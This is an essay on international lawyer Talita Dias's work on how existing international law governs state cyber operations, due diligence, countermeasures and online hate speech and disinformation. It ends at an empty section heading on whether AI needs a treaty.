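# Talita Dias on international law, cyber operations and artificial intelligence

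## Dias's career and the case that existing law covers cyberspace

Talita Dias, who has also published as Talita de Souza Dias, is an international lawyer who studies how the law between states applies to digital technology. Her central claim is that existing rules bind governments whatever technology they use, including when they hack a foreign network or adopt a new kind of software. She makes that claim most fully in *Drawing the Cyber Baseline* (2022), which she wrote with Dapo Akande, a professor of international law at Oxford, and Antonio Coco, a lecturer at the University of Essex.

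Dias earned her first law degree at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and a master's and a doctorate at Oxford, where she wrote her thesis on international criminal law. She held research posts at Oxford and led work on emerging technologies at Chatham House, a policy institute in London. She then ran government relations and research on global AI governance at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. By April 2026 she had moved to the University of Exeter as a Senior Research Fellow, according to Exeter Law School's *Human Rights Risks of Autonomous AI Agents* (2026).

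### How international law binds states

States have no common legislature, so international law binds them mainly through their own consent and conduct. A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them in practice and accept them as law. This acceptance is called *opinio juris*, a state's belief that it acts as it does because the law requires or permits it. Practice without this belief does not create custom; governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents and also refrain from arresting them, but they consider only the second a legal duty. Dias's argument is about "general international law", the term lawyers use for rules that bind every state, whether through custom, general principles or treaties that all states have ratified.

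Before anyone can hold a state responsible for a breach, they must attribute the act to it, which means treating it in law as the state's own act. A state is responsible for what its army and intelligence services do, and for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but it is not responsible in the same way for every criminal who rents a server in its territory.

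Two ideas come up constantly in disputes over cyber operations, which use computers or networks to gain access to, disrupt, damage or influence something. One is sovereignty. The online toolkit of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, takes its definition from a 1928 arbitration, which described sovereignty as independence, or the exclusive right to exercise the functions of a state in a territory. The other is non-intervention, the rule against coercive interference in another state's internal or external affairs. Interference breaks this rule only if it is coercive, so a government may criticise a foreign election but may not alter the vote count.

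States disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break or only a principle behind narrower rules. The UK government took the second view in 2021, saying that sovereignty by itself gives no clear basis for a prohibition on cyber conduct beyond that of non-intervention. Norway's position from the same year, reproduced by CCDCOE, is that sovereignty is also a primary rule, and that a breach depends on the nature, scale and consequences of the intrusion. The Czech Republic gives a more specific list of violations, also in the CCDCOE toolkit, which includes operations that disrupt infrastructure with a significant impact on the economy or public health.

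If a state's hackers wipe the servers of a foreign power company and do serious economic damage, but don't try to influence its government's decisions, they have violated sovereignty on the Czech view. On the British view, they have broken international law only if non-intervention or another specific rule covers the case. Kułaga (2024) sorted governments' views into three models in *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*. Chatham House observed that some states endorse non-intervention but don't mention sovereignty, perhaps deliberately.

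### "Drawing the Cyber Baseline"

By 2021 all UN members had agreed by consensus that international law applies to states' use of information and communications technologies, but several governments denied that particular rules did. The UK rejected a sovereignty rule. Russia and China questioned the application of humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, arguing that it could further militarise cyberspace. Argentina, Israel and the UK rejected a binding duty of due diligence, which would require states to make reasonable efforts against harmful operations from their territory.

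Akande and colleagues find two assumptions behind most such denials. One is that international law does not require a standard of conduct that states have labelled voluntary. The other, which takes up most of the article, is that cyberspace is a new domain, and that an existing rule applies there only once cyber-specific practice and *opinio juris* show that states accept it. If this were true, lawyers would need fresh evidence for every rule and would find very little, because states conduct many cyber operations in secret and most governments had published no view on the law when the article appeared. In 2020, Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schondorf, made the most careful case for demanding such evidence. He argued that one cannot presume that a customary rule from the physical world carries over, and must first check that the older practice is closely related to the cyber activity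 and that the *opinio juris* behind it was not specific to its domain.

In their reply, Akande and colleagues distinguish general rules from rules that carry their own limits. Freedom of navigation on the high seas, for example, does not extend to territorial waters, because the practice behind it concerns only the high seas. The rule against arresting another state's serving head has no such limit and applies wherever and however the arrest is made. Akande and colleagues argue that where neither text nor practice limits a rule, lawyers may not read a limit into it. This argument is hard to resist for treaties with broad wording. It is less secure for custom, because a customary rule has no text and the older practice all took place offline. Schondorf wants to examine whether that practice supports a broad rule or a narrow one. The two sides are closer than they sound, since Akande and colleagues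 also want lawyers to assess each rule on its own terms. But when the evidence does not show whether a rule is limited, Akande and colleagues would apply it, while Schondorf would hesitate.

Next they address the concept of a domain. The vocabulary of land, sea, air and space comes from the law of armed conflict, where it helps classify battlefields. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded soldiers on land and the Second protects those at sea, but the ban on attacking civilians applies everywhere. Nobody designed the concept to exempt an activity from the law. This argument seems right, and it answers the cruder versions of the objection.

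It is harder to explain how an old customary rule applies to a new situation. A lawyer can interpret the rule, as with a treaty, or deduce a specific rule from a general one. On one scholarly reading, the International Court of Justice used deduction in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Albania had failed to warn British ships of mines in its waters, and the Court derived a duty to warn from, among other things, every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Akande and colleagues conclude that new customary rules can develop from existing ones. They concede that deduction may not always suffice on its own. In those cases, it creates a strong presumption and reduces the amount of cyber-specific practice a lawyer must find, but some is still needed.

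The article then argues that cyberspace is not a space. The novelist William Gibson, who attached the word to computers in the 1980s, later called it an effective buzzword without real meaning. Early internet activists used it to portray the network as a jurisdiction beyond the reach of states. The article holds that there is only hardware, the software and data that run on it, and the people who build and use it, all located somewhere. In the SolarWinds breach of 2020, hackers slipped malicious code into the updates of a widely used network-monitoring program, and the losses fell on actual companies and agencies. This description is sound, but it adds less to the article's case than any other point, because if domains do not decide which rules apply, it does not matter whether cyberspace is one. A government can also accept that every server is in some state's territory and still ask how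 a rule about territory applies to a file with copies in six countries.

The best authority, the International Court of Justice, supports the claim that international law is technology-neutral. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court held that the UN Charter's provisions on force apply to any use of force, regardless of the weapon. It also held that humanitarian law governs nuclear weapons even though most of that law predates them. Akande and colleagues infer that anyone who wants to exclude digital technology from a general rule must show that states have made an exception for it. This argument is close to conclusive for the use of force and the conduct of war, but for other rules it is only a good analogy, because the Court relied on the Charter's wording and the humanitarian character of the laws of war, neither of which helps much with sovereignty.

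In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts drew up a list of "voluntary, non-binding" norms for states' conduct online. One is that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber acts from their territory, which closely follows the Corfu Channel obligation. Israel and the UK infer from the voluntary label that no binding duty of this kind exists online. Akande and colleagues answer that a non-binding recommendation cannot repeal existing law. Another norm on the list is that states should not damage critical infrastructure contrary to their obligations under international law, which would be contradictory if listing an obligation made it optional. In 2021 UN members also agreed that the norms do not replace or alter binding obligations.

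The clause preserves existing obligations, so states did not abolish a rule by restating it as advice. But it does not show which obligations exist. Britain argues that the voluntary label is evidence against a customary duty, because governments that call a standard voluntary presumably do not believe that the law requires it, and without that belief there is no custom. Citing the clause therefore rebuts the British argument only if the general duty already covered digital technology before the experts wrote their list.

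A critic can accept all of this and still object that agreeing that the law applies leaves open what it requires. In the nuclear weapons opinion, for example, the Court held that the law applied but could not decide whether using such weapons would be unlawful when a state's very survival was at stake. The UK likewise accepts that international law governs cyber operations but denies both a sovereignty rule and a duty of due diligence. Its doubt about sovereignty is not specific to cyberspace, since it asks for a clearly established prohibition in any field. If no separate rule of sovereignty exists offline, a presumption that offline rules apply online cannot establish one for cyberspace.

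Akande and colleagues admit that some "loose ends" need tying, given the speed and reach of digital networks. Their argument is strongest as an allocation of the burden of proof. Under it, a government starts by presuming that existing law applies to cyberspace and treats silence as support for that presumption.

### The Oxford Process

By then Dias had spent two years working on the content of the law through the Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace. A wave of cyberattacks on health care early in the COVID-19 pandemic prompted the process; Temple Law mentions disruptions at the University Hospital Brno and a psychiatric hospital, both in the Czech Republic. In May 2020 Akande and Duncan Hollis of Temple University brought international lawyers together for a two-day online workshop, which Microsoft and the Japanese government sponsored. According to the compendium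 of the Oxford Process (2022), the participants agreed that international law prohibits state cyber operations with serious adverse consequences for essential medical services abroad. They disagreed about the legal basis, with some relying on non-intervention and others on sovereignty, human rights or humanitarian law.

The organisers used this approach in their five statements, which cover health care, vaccine research, elections, information operations and ransomware. Each statement lists a few protections that the signatories agree on, often without settling which legal rule provides them. Technical evidence sometimes changed the lawyers' minds. At the workshop on vaccines, a security expert explained that merely entering a network with trial data could force researchers to declare the trial failed, and the resulting statement treats the intrusion itself as harmful.

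The method's list of agreed outcomes gives little help with cases it doesn't cover. Lawyers who agree for different reasons on how the law treats a hospital attack may well disagree about a slow theft of patient records that interrupts no treatment.

The health-care statement appeared on 21 May 2020, the day before an informal Security Council meeting on cyber stability. The University of Oxford's *International lawyers* (2020) reported that more than 120 international lawyers had signed by 10 June, and the compendium puts the number at 150. The list in ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on the International Law Protections Against Cyber Operations* includes Bruno Simma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Zhixiong Huang of Wuhan University. Michael Schmitt, general editor of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, the best-known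 scholarly restatement of cyber law, also signed. Serving lawyers from Japan's foreign ministry and the Red Cross signed too, but the list gives affiliations for identification only, and no government signed.

Dias was a signatory and a member of the small core team, and she wrote several background papers with Coco and their colleague Tsvetelina van Benthem. EU Cyber Direct's *Talita Dias* credits her as a founding member and a co-author of the statements, while the compendium names Akande and Hollis as the conveners.

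Scholars' statements are not legally binding. The Statute of the International Court of Justice treats the writings of leading jurists as a subsidiary means of determining the law, and customary law still has to come from states. A long list of signatories is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who disagree do not sign. The statements matter if governments take them up, and some have taken notice. The Czech Republic, for example, mentions both the Oxford Process and the Tallinn Manual in its position paper. The organisers' own assessment, given in the compendium, is that hardly any intergovernmental meeting on the subject passes without mention of the project.

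### How many states have spoken

A government can publish a national position, a statement of how it thinks international law applies to cyber activities. In 2025 Kubo Mačák of Exeter, Dias and Ágnes Kasper of the CCDCOE published the *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, a 176-page guide for officials who draft these statements. It covers a state's reasons for having a position, the drafting process, the legal topics and the presentation. The team consulted 77 officials from 46 states at meetings in Washington, Singapore and Addis Ababa. In the University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions*, Dias said that most published positions come from the global North. She added that drafting a position is worthwhile even if the state never publishes it, because the process makes ministries talk to each other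 and prepares the state for negotiations.

The handbook is in slight tension with the 2022 article, which linked calls for more national statements to the mistaken search for cyber-specific practice. The two are compatible if the statements help to interpret rules that already apply, and Akande and colleagues expressly allowed later state practice to be used that way.

Dias's Exeter project, announced in May 2026, extends the work to Africa in partnership with the African Union and experts from the German development agency GIZ. It offers a workshop in Addis Ababa, simulation exercises and comments on draft positions. The University of Exeter's *Major new study will empower African nations to harness international law* counted 37 published national positions, of which only Kenya's came from an African state. The count covers individual states, so it leaves out the common position that African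 governments adopted through the African Union in 2024.

The total was still 37 in October 2026, according to *New study reveals how national cyber positions can shape the future* (Maddern, 2026) and *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). Fewer than one in five UN members have therefore published their own view. The total was 30 when work on the handbook began, according to the University of Exeter.

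If every rule needed cyber-specific support, published national positions would provide little basis for any law. On the view that existing law applies to cyberspace by default, the rules apply without such support, but states that publish positions have more influence over what the rules mean. Maddern reports that a study by Mačák found the legal value of these positions unsettled and urged governments to state in the text what legal effect they intend. A state that publishes nothing has no comparable way to explain how others should interpret its silence.

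## What states must do to prevent cyber harm

Governments' published positions on due diligence conflict, which matters most when nobody can prove who carried out an attack. Hackers use virtual private networks and fake their machines' addresses, so investigators often can't trace an operation to its source. Even when they can, the culprits may be criminals who work for no government. Lawyers therefore ask what a state should have done about hackers who used its territory.

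Coco and de Souza Dias argue in *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021) that several existing rules require states to make reasonable efforts against cyber harm. Dias and Coco expanded the argument in *Cyber due diligence in international law* (2022), an Oxford report of about 200 pages that adds a chapter on practical measures. The Japanese government funded both works.

### One standard, several duties

Two texts dominated the debate at the time. Under the UN experts' voluntary norm of 2015, states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber acts from their territory. Rule 6 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 presents a similar idea as binding customary law. It requires states to exercise due diligence against cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them.

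A government that rejects Rule 6 may conclude that it has no legal duty to act. Coco and de Souza Dias trace this "all-or-nothing" choice to treating due diligence as a single rule. They regard it as a standard of conduct that appears in many rules, much as reasonable care does in domestic law. A patient who sues a surgeon, for example, sues over the surgeon's failure to take the care he owed her. A state likewise breaks a particular obligation by failing to make reasonable efforts, and that obligation determines which harms the state had to address and whom it had to protect.

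The standard dates back to at least 1872, when the arbitrators in the Alabama Claims case held Britain liable for Confederate warships that left its ports during the American Civil War, because it had not used due diligence to stop them.

Coco and de Souza Dias call these duties protective obligations. The harm can come from a foreign army, a gang or an accident, so the victim doesn't need to attribute it to a state, only to show that the host state failed to do what it should have done. This helps the victim, but the victim must now prove what the host government knew. According to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the Court in the Corfu Channel case refused to infer knowledge merely because the harm originated on a state's territory.

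### The four protective obligations

The Corfu Channel principle, the 1949 rule against knowingly hosting acts contrary to other states' rights, protects those states and, through them, their nationals. Coco and de Souza Dias find no minimum level of damage in it, and think the Tallinn experts borrowed their "serious adverse consequences" threshold from the no-harm principle. If a gang briefly defaces a minor government website, the host state is not responsible, but only because the defacement may violate no right. Election interference may violate a right even if it damages no machines. But this test depends on what sovereignty prohibits, which is disputed. On the British view that sovereignty alone prohibits nothing, fewer acts are contrary to a state's rights, so the host state has fewer acts to prevent.

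A state's duty to prevent cyber harm arises when it knows, or should have known, of a serious risk, but it breaches the duty only if the harm occurs. Every state must have a minimum apparatus, such as cybercrime laws and the means to enforce them, though how much it needs depends on its resources. It must also use the capacity it has as well as it reasonably can, so a state with good monitoring tools has to do more than one without them. In many cases, reporting an incident and sharing information is enough.

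The Tallinn experts limited the duty to operations that are under way or about to begin, because prevention is technically hard and monitoring threatens privacy. Coco and de Souza Dias reply that a duty of reasonable effort never demands the impossible, and that any monitoring must comply with human rights law. Governments have been more cautious about what a state can be expected to know. UNIDIR notes that the UN experts' report of 2021 refers to a state that is aware of the wrongful act or "has been notified in good faith". The report imposes no duty to monitor all activity.

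The no-harm principle goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration of 1941, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States. A state must take appropriate measures to prevent significant harm from crossing its borders, even when the harm comes from lawful activities, so the victim need not show that anyone violated a right. The International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 legal experts, wrote in 2001 that significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. Even a small chance of disaster can be enough to trigger this duty. The principle covers harm to people and property abroad, and Coco and de Souza Dias would include financial loss, corrupted data and breakdowns of private networks. A state must act on foreseeable risks and keep up with technical change, and this may require more vigilance than the Corfu Channel principle does.

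They argue that under the no-harm principle, a state that fails to prevent harm becomes liable to compensate the victim, and acts unlawfully only if it does not pay. This would let governments make amends without admitting a wrong. But the Commission's 2001 text requires states to take all appropriate measures to prevent harm, so a state that took none would seem to have broken that obligation before the victim sought compensation.

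Human rights treaties and custom require a state to protect people within its jurisdiction from companies, criminals and foreign governments as well as from its own officials. The duty covers any harm that impairs a right, such as privacy, free expression or life, even if the harm does not cross a border. The state must act on threats it could reasonably foresee and, unlike under the Corfu Channel principle, must also look for them. Reasonable effort includes laws that let victims sue and prosecutors investigate, and rules for the companies that run most of the internet. Coco and de Souza Dias hold that a state can breach the duty through carelessness even if the harm never happens. The authorities they cite for this mostly concern the right to life and the ban on ill-treatment, so the point is less secure for privacy.

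Jurisdiction is the hard part. A state has jurisdiction over its own territory and, according to most human rights bodies, over people abroad whom it physically controls. Several of these bodies extend it to the foreseeable effects that companies and others based in the state have abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee uses the broadest test, which is whether the state controls the victim's enjoyment of the right. That test would suit remote hacking, but many lawyers oppose applying it to duties to protect because governments lack the necessary powers outside their territory. Coco and de Souza Dias reply that no state has to do more than it can.

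The law of armed conflict adds two duties, which mainly protect civilians and other victims of war. Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 requires all states, including those at peace, to ensure respect for the conventions. Coco and de Souza Dias read it as a duty to use whatever influence a state has against foreseeable cyber operations that would violate the law of armed conflict, though some scholars read it more narrowly. Reasonable effort can mean a diplomatic protest, a refusal to assist the violator or an investigation. Article 58 of the First Additional Protocol requires the parties to a conflict to take feasible precautions to shield civilians under their control from attacks, for example by separating military networks from civilian ones. Lawyers still disagree about whether an operation that only corrupts data or interrupts a system counts as an attack.

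### A hospital attack through two countries

Suppose criminals in State A rent servers in State C and use them to encrypt the records of a hospital in State B. Doctors cancel operations, and nobody finds evidence that State A's government was involved.

Coco and de Souza Dias treat the cyber campaigns against health care during the pandemic as clearly contrary to the targeted states' rights, so B can probably meet that part of the Corfu Channel test. If A's police had a file on the gang and did not act on it, A knew of the risk and could have acted. If A has no cybercrime law and nobody to enforce one, it cannot easily plead ignorance, because lacking both is itself a failing. If A first hears of the gang from B, it must do what it can, such as seizing machines and questioning suspects.

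C is less likely to know about the operation, since it may have thousands of rented servers on its territory and no reason to suspect these. Coco and de Souza Dias extend the duty to states that an operation merely passes through, but only if the state knew or should have known of the risk and could have acted. Other scholars dispute this extension. Both conditions are easy to meet once B sends C the server addresses, because C then knows of the risk and can order the hosting company to disconnect the machines. If C then does nothing, it may be in clearer breach than A, even though it may have had no duty to act at first.

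The no-harm principle covers the cancelled operations without requiring a debate about B's rights, because the Commission lists human health among the interests that significant harm can affect. The principle fits A better than C because the 2001 articles address the state where the activity originates, and lawyers would have to argue over whether a relay server counts as an origin.

Under human rights law, the patients' strongest claim is against B, which had to take reasonable steps to protect its hospitals. Their claim against A depends on whether jurisdiction extends to harm abroad, which is disputed, and their claim against C is weaker still. The law of armed conflict would apply only if the attack were part of a war. B would then have to take precautions to protect the hospital, and A and C would have to use any influence they had over the attackers.

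Dias and Coco group the practical measures into laws, technical procedures, organisational structures, capacity building and international cooperation. In this example cooperation matters most, because the duties of A and C depend on knowledge that they may get from B's warning.

### The sceptical states

Coco and de Souza Dias name four states that questioned or rejected a binding duty. Argentina, Israel and, less clearly, New Zealand did so in 2020, and the United Kingdom did so in 2021. They contrast these with supportive statements from about fifteen governments, including France, Japan and Peru. They also cite an EU call for due diligence during the pandemic, which twelve non-members supported. They think the supporters "overshadow" the sceptics.

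The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because states describe the duty differently. France refers to acts that international law prohibits, Finland to activities that cause serious harm, and the Netherlands to a violated right combined with serious consequences. These differences are to be expected if there are several duties, but a sceptic can equally take them as a sign that states have not settled on any. A better reply to the sceptic is that a government can doubt a special rule for cyberspace without denying the Corfu Channel principle, which the Court stated in general terms. That reply will not satisfy Israel, which wants proof that older custom applies to cyberspace. In June 2026 UNIDIR still listed as open questions the legal status of due diligence, the conduct and knowledge it requires, and the threshold of harm.

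### Environmental cases and the International Law Commission

Much of the detail in the no-harm principle comes from disputes about fumes and rivers, and that detail may not transfer to data and services. Coco and de Souza Dias point out that the Trail Smelter tribunal referred to injurious acts in general and drew on cases about weapons and the treatment of foreigners. The 2001 articles also cover harm to persons and property. But the Commission limited those articles to physical harm, which Coco and de Souza Dias attribute in a footnote to its wish to keep the topic manageable. The Commission therefore neither rejected nor codified a wider principle. The analogy is strongest for an interrupted service such as the hospital's, where people suffer physically, and weakest for copied data, because the owner still has the file and it is hard to say when the loss becomes significant.

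The International Law Commission returned to the subject in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who writes reports for the others to debate, according to its *Due diligence in international law* (2025). The Commission says her first report, dated 4 March 2026, surveys material from the late nineteenth century onwards and identifies questions for later work. UNIDIR adds that she acknowledges the unclear legal character of due diligence and proposes to look for elements common to general international law and special regimes. The report leaves open whether states have a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace.

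In *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, a February lecture at Cambridge, Ridings (2026) observed that scholars have moved from treating due diligence as a separate obligation to treating it as a standard attached to other obligations. Coco and Dias took the latter view in 2021. In *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021) instead places it among the secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible, rather than the primary rules, which determine what a state must do.

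In the Commission's July debate, Mario Oyarzábal, an Argentine member who sits in a personal capacity, warned that some elements of environmental models might fit general international law only if distorted (Oyarzábal, 2026, *Declaración de Mario Oyarzábal sobre el Primer Informe sobre la Diligencia Debida*). He suggested treating the no-harm rule as the general foundation, the principle of prevention as its environmental version, and due diligence as the standard for judging compliance. Under this scheme, the threshold of significant harm belongs to environmental law, so Coco and Dias could keep a no-harm principle for cyberspace but would need another source for its threshold.

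Oyarzábal also recalled that the International Law Association, whose study supplies part of their definition of due diligence, had ended its study group for lack of a method that worked across fields. He was closer to them on capacity and wanted the Commission to consider it when judging a state's efforts. He asked for "should have known" to be analysed more closely, because better technology increases what a government ought to know. He agreed with Ridings that it was too early to choose between primary and secondary rules.

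### What an injured state may do

The American scholars Eric Jensen and Sean Watts raised a different worry in 2017, that a cyber duty of due diligence might destabilise relations between states. In Coco and de Souza Dias's summary, more unlawful conduct online could lead to more litigation and more countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state may take to make a wrongdoing state comply with the law. Under a duty of prevention, even a government that attacked nobody could face both. Coco and de Souza Dias mention this danger without answering it. How serious it is depends on how tightly the law limits countermeasures, the subject of Dias's 2024 Chatham House research paper, *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*.

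Dias begins with the ransomware attacks that crippled public services in Costa Rica in 2022. Teachers went unpaid, and doctors could not open patients' records. Two criminal groups based in Russia demanded $25 million, which Costa Rica refused to pay. Even if no state directed the groups, states with influence over them could be responsible for failing to prevent the attacks. In that case, Costa Rica could have taken countermeasures such as disabling the servers, freezing assets or withholding payments it owed.

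Brazil, China and Cuba have objected to countermeasures in cyberspace, but GCSP's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024) records agreement among European and Chinese scholars that a general right to take them has a basis in customary law. The conditions are strict. The target state must actually have broken the law, and a state that acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief may itself be responsible for a breach. The aim must be to make the other state stop or repair the wrong, not to punish it. The measure must be temporary, reversible as far as possible and commensurate with the injury, and it may not involve force or violate human rights. The United States and a few other states hold that a state may exceed the injury when that is necessary to make the other state comply. Dias rejects this view because it could excuse punishment and escalation.

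Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must demand that the wrongdoer stop or make reparation. Five states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Costa Rica, have suggested an exception for urgent cases. Dias finds too little state practice to support one and sees little need for it, since a demand can take any form and the state may act immediately afterwards. She accepts, however, that a state may omit advance notice of the countermeasure itself if notice would defeat its purpose and a peaceful settlement remains possible. In the hospital case, A or C may not know of the attack until B complains, and without that knowledge there may be no breach for B to respond to. If B relies only on the no-harm principle as Coco and Dias describe it, B must also wait until A fails to compensate it.

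The servers in C are the hardest problem. If B disables them and C has done nothing wrong, the law excuses B only in relation to A, and B is still responsible for any violation of C's rights. It is better for B to ask C to disconnect them, and to consider countermeasures against C only if C could help and does not. Limits like these reduce the danger that Jensen and Watts describe, but each injured state must still judge the facts for itself, often in a hurry. What another government knew is among the hardest facts to establish.

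Some victims lack the means to respond. Dias finds insufficient evidence that states injured only indirectly may take their own countermeasures, though support for the idea has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Other states may help the victim with its countermeasures if their help breaks no other rule. In 2022 Costa Rica sought technical assistance from the United States, Israel, Spain and Microsoft.

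## From online speech to AI, 2020 to 2024

People have a right to say untrue things, though not to encrypt a hospital's records, so a state that must try to prevent harm from speech must also leave most speech alone. Dias worked on this conflict for several years and wrote her first work on AI during the same period. At Oxford she led Just Speech, which aimed to piece together the international rules on online hate and advise governments and platforms on their responsibilities, according to the University of Oxford's *Tackling online hate speech*. ELAC, her institute there, also lists Beat the Algorithm, a project to make the software that recommends and removes posts consistent with human rights.

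### What states must prohibit and what they may restrict

Dias (2022) bases her account in *Tackling online hate speech through content moderation* on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that then had 173 parties. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. A government may restrict that freedom only if the restriction passes every part of a test.

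Under the requirement of legality, a law must describe the restriction clearly enough for ordinary people to know what it covers. The restriction must also serve one of the legitimate aims listed in Article 19: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. It must be necessary, so a government may not delete a post if a warning label would do. It must also be proportionate, meaning the burden on the speaker has to match the seriousness of the speech and the importance of the aim.

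Article 20 requires governments to prohibit by law any propaganda for war, and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. On Dias's reading, the speaker must intend to incite and must create an imminent risk, but nobody has to act on the words. Outside the most serious cases, the prohibition can be civil or administrative. She also follows a UN expert in extending the protected characteristics to sex, disability, sexual orientation and others. This fits how human rights law has developed, but it goes beyond the three grounds listed in the treaty, and each addition widens what governments must ban.

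Several states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, have entered reservations to Article 20 to protect free expression at home. Dias (2023), in *Study on International Norms for Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI)*, argues that the core duties underlying the article still bind these states as customary law. Her argument is stronger for a general duty to protect people from incitement than for a duty to pass a particular law, and she accepts that states may protect people by other means.

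Dias calls hateful speech that falls short of incitement "limited" speech. Article 19 allows states to restrict it but does not require them to, and freedom remains the rule. To decide whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate, she looks at the history of similar language in that society, the speaker's influence, the audience, the directness of the attack and the reach of the medium. She also adds a factor of her own, the vulnerability of the people attacked. During an armed conflict, a government might therefore order the temporary removal of vague expressions of hatred that would merit only a label in a calmer society.

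Attacks on institutions, such as a religion or a government, are normally free speech, and blasphemy laws that punish such criticism violate the covenant. A moderator still has to check whether an attack on a religion is really aimed at its followers.

### What Dias asks of platforms

Most of this speech appears on services run by private companies, which have no direct obligations under international human rights law. Dias relies instead on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. They should exercise due diligence to prevent and reduce the harm they do, and offer victims a remedy. The principles are not binding, but the OECD used the same kind of framework in its 2026 guidance for companies that develop or use AI.

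Dias thinks that only a law, not a platform's own rules, may limit otherwise protected speech on the largest platforms, because they have become part of public space. She concludes that states must pass laws that define the speech at issue, the measures available and how platforms should apply them.

When a post is clearly incitement, such as a call to kill members of an ethnic group, Dias wants platforms to act before their recommendation software spreads it. A program may hold the post back, but a person must check the decision and the author must be able to contest it. If it is unclear whether a post is incitement, the platform should leave it up with a label or make it less prominent.

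Dias thought that software should never remove limited speech by itself, even temporarily, because algorithms lacked the necessary grasp of context. Language models have since become much better at judging context, and can often distinguish a user who repeats a slur from one who quotes it in protest. Her argument for human review now depends more on the speaker's right to a hearing than on the software's weakness.

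Dias concedes that no company will ever employ enough moderators. She proposes that randomly chosen users from a country or region serve as jurors and vote on whether a post should stay, with their decisions kept in a public record. Jurors in a divided country may share the prejudices of its majority, so she would let especially exposed users, such as women journalists, nominate an independent body to decide instead. Courts would make the final decision. The scheme would make moderation less dependent on the companies, but Dias only outlines it and does not estimate how many jurors it would need or how fast they could work.

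### One false election post

The Oxford Process addressed disinformation in a June 2021 statement, which Dias signed along with 110 other lawyers. ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace* defines information operations as any use of digital resources to change or reinforce an audience's attitudes or behaviour. That covers a charity's advertisements as well as a foreign propaganda campaign, so an operation isn't unlawful just because it fits the definition. Lawyers have to look at what someone said, who said it and what it was likely to cause.

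Suppose that two days before an election, an anonymous user posts an AI-generated video in which a well-known official falsely announces that one city will vote a week late.

In her 2023 study, Dias starts from the position that Article 19 protects even false information, so the state needs a reason other than falsity to remove the video. Article 20 does not provide one, because the video neither promotes war nor incites hatred. If the video blamed the delay on an ethnic minority and urged viewers to attack them, the state would have to act.

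The state must therefore meet the test in Article 19. A general ban on "fake news" would probably fail on legality, because people could not tell in advance what it covered. A law against knowingly false statements about when and where to vote is much clearer. The aim is legitimate, because the video threatens other people's right to vote. Necessity depends largely on how much time is left before the election. A label with the correct date might be enough two weeks before, but removal is easier to defend with two days to go and copies spreading.

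To keep penalties proportionate, Dias would reserve criminal sanctions for very serious speech, such as incitement to violence, and would use takedowns, suspensions or civil liability against manipulation. This would be an argument against laws in some American states that make it a crime to deceive people about when or where to vote.

The use of AI settles none of these questions. Dias observes that AI can make such campaigns cheaper, more persuasive and harder to detect, which increases the harm a state can foresee. But a label that only identified the video as artificial would not help a voter who still believed the date it gave.

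Nobody may ever find out whether the video kept any voters at home. Dias accepts that information does wider damage only when people act on it, so the causal link is often indirect. But she argues that the key rules depend on whether harm was foreseeable and do not require proof that the speech caused it.

If a foreign intelligence service made the video, it could not invoke freedom of expression. Dias would treat the operation as a violation of sovereignty, because only a government can run elections. She would also treat it as unlawful intervention if it was coercive, including through deception. Britain rejects the sovereignty argument, and lawyers can still argue about whether deceiving voters coerces their state. The injured state might disable the computers behind the campaign as a countermeasure. It could not justify silencing its own citizens who had shared the video the same way,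 because countermeasures may not violate their freedom of expression.

### The danger of censorship

A duty to prevent harmful speech gives governments a pretext for suppressing speech they dislike. Dias's 2022 paper cites reports that Turkey, Israel and Russia had silenced opposing or minority views in the name of fighting online hate. Governments can also get companies to censor speech. If a law is vague and the fines for leaving up illegal content are high, a platform's safest course is to delete anything that might be illegal.

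Dias argues that the duty to protect people from speech must be carried out within the limits of Article 19. The Oxford statement takes the same position and adds that states must let companies run their services in ways consistent with users' rights. Dias wants narrow definitions, human review, appeals for authors and the people they target, published reports on removals, and access to a court. She cites Germany, which amended its law on illegal online content to add appeals and arbitration after critics objected to the lack of judicial oversight.

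This is a good answer to a government that claims international law obliges it to censor. It protects the people living under that government less, because most of the safeguards need independent judges, and the states most likely to abuse the duty often lack them. "Public order" and "national security" are also flexible grounds. Dias asks courts to interpret them strictly, but a court under political pressure may not do so.

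Some of her own arguments increase the risk. A 1936 broadcasting convention, which still has 29 parties, requires states to stop transmissions that harm "good international understanding" through statements they should know to be false. Dias says the convention arguably reflects wider duties that extend to the internet. A government could easily use such wording against foreign critics, with Article 19 as the only obstacle.

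### Whether AI needs a treaty

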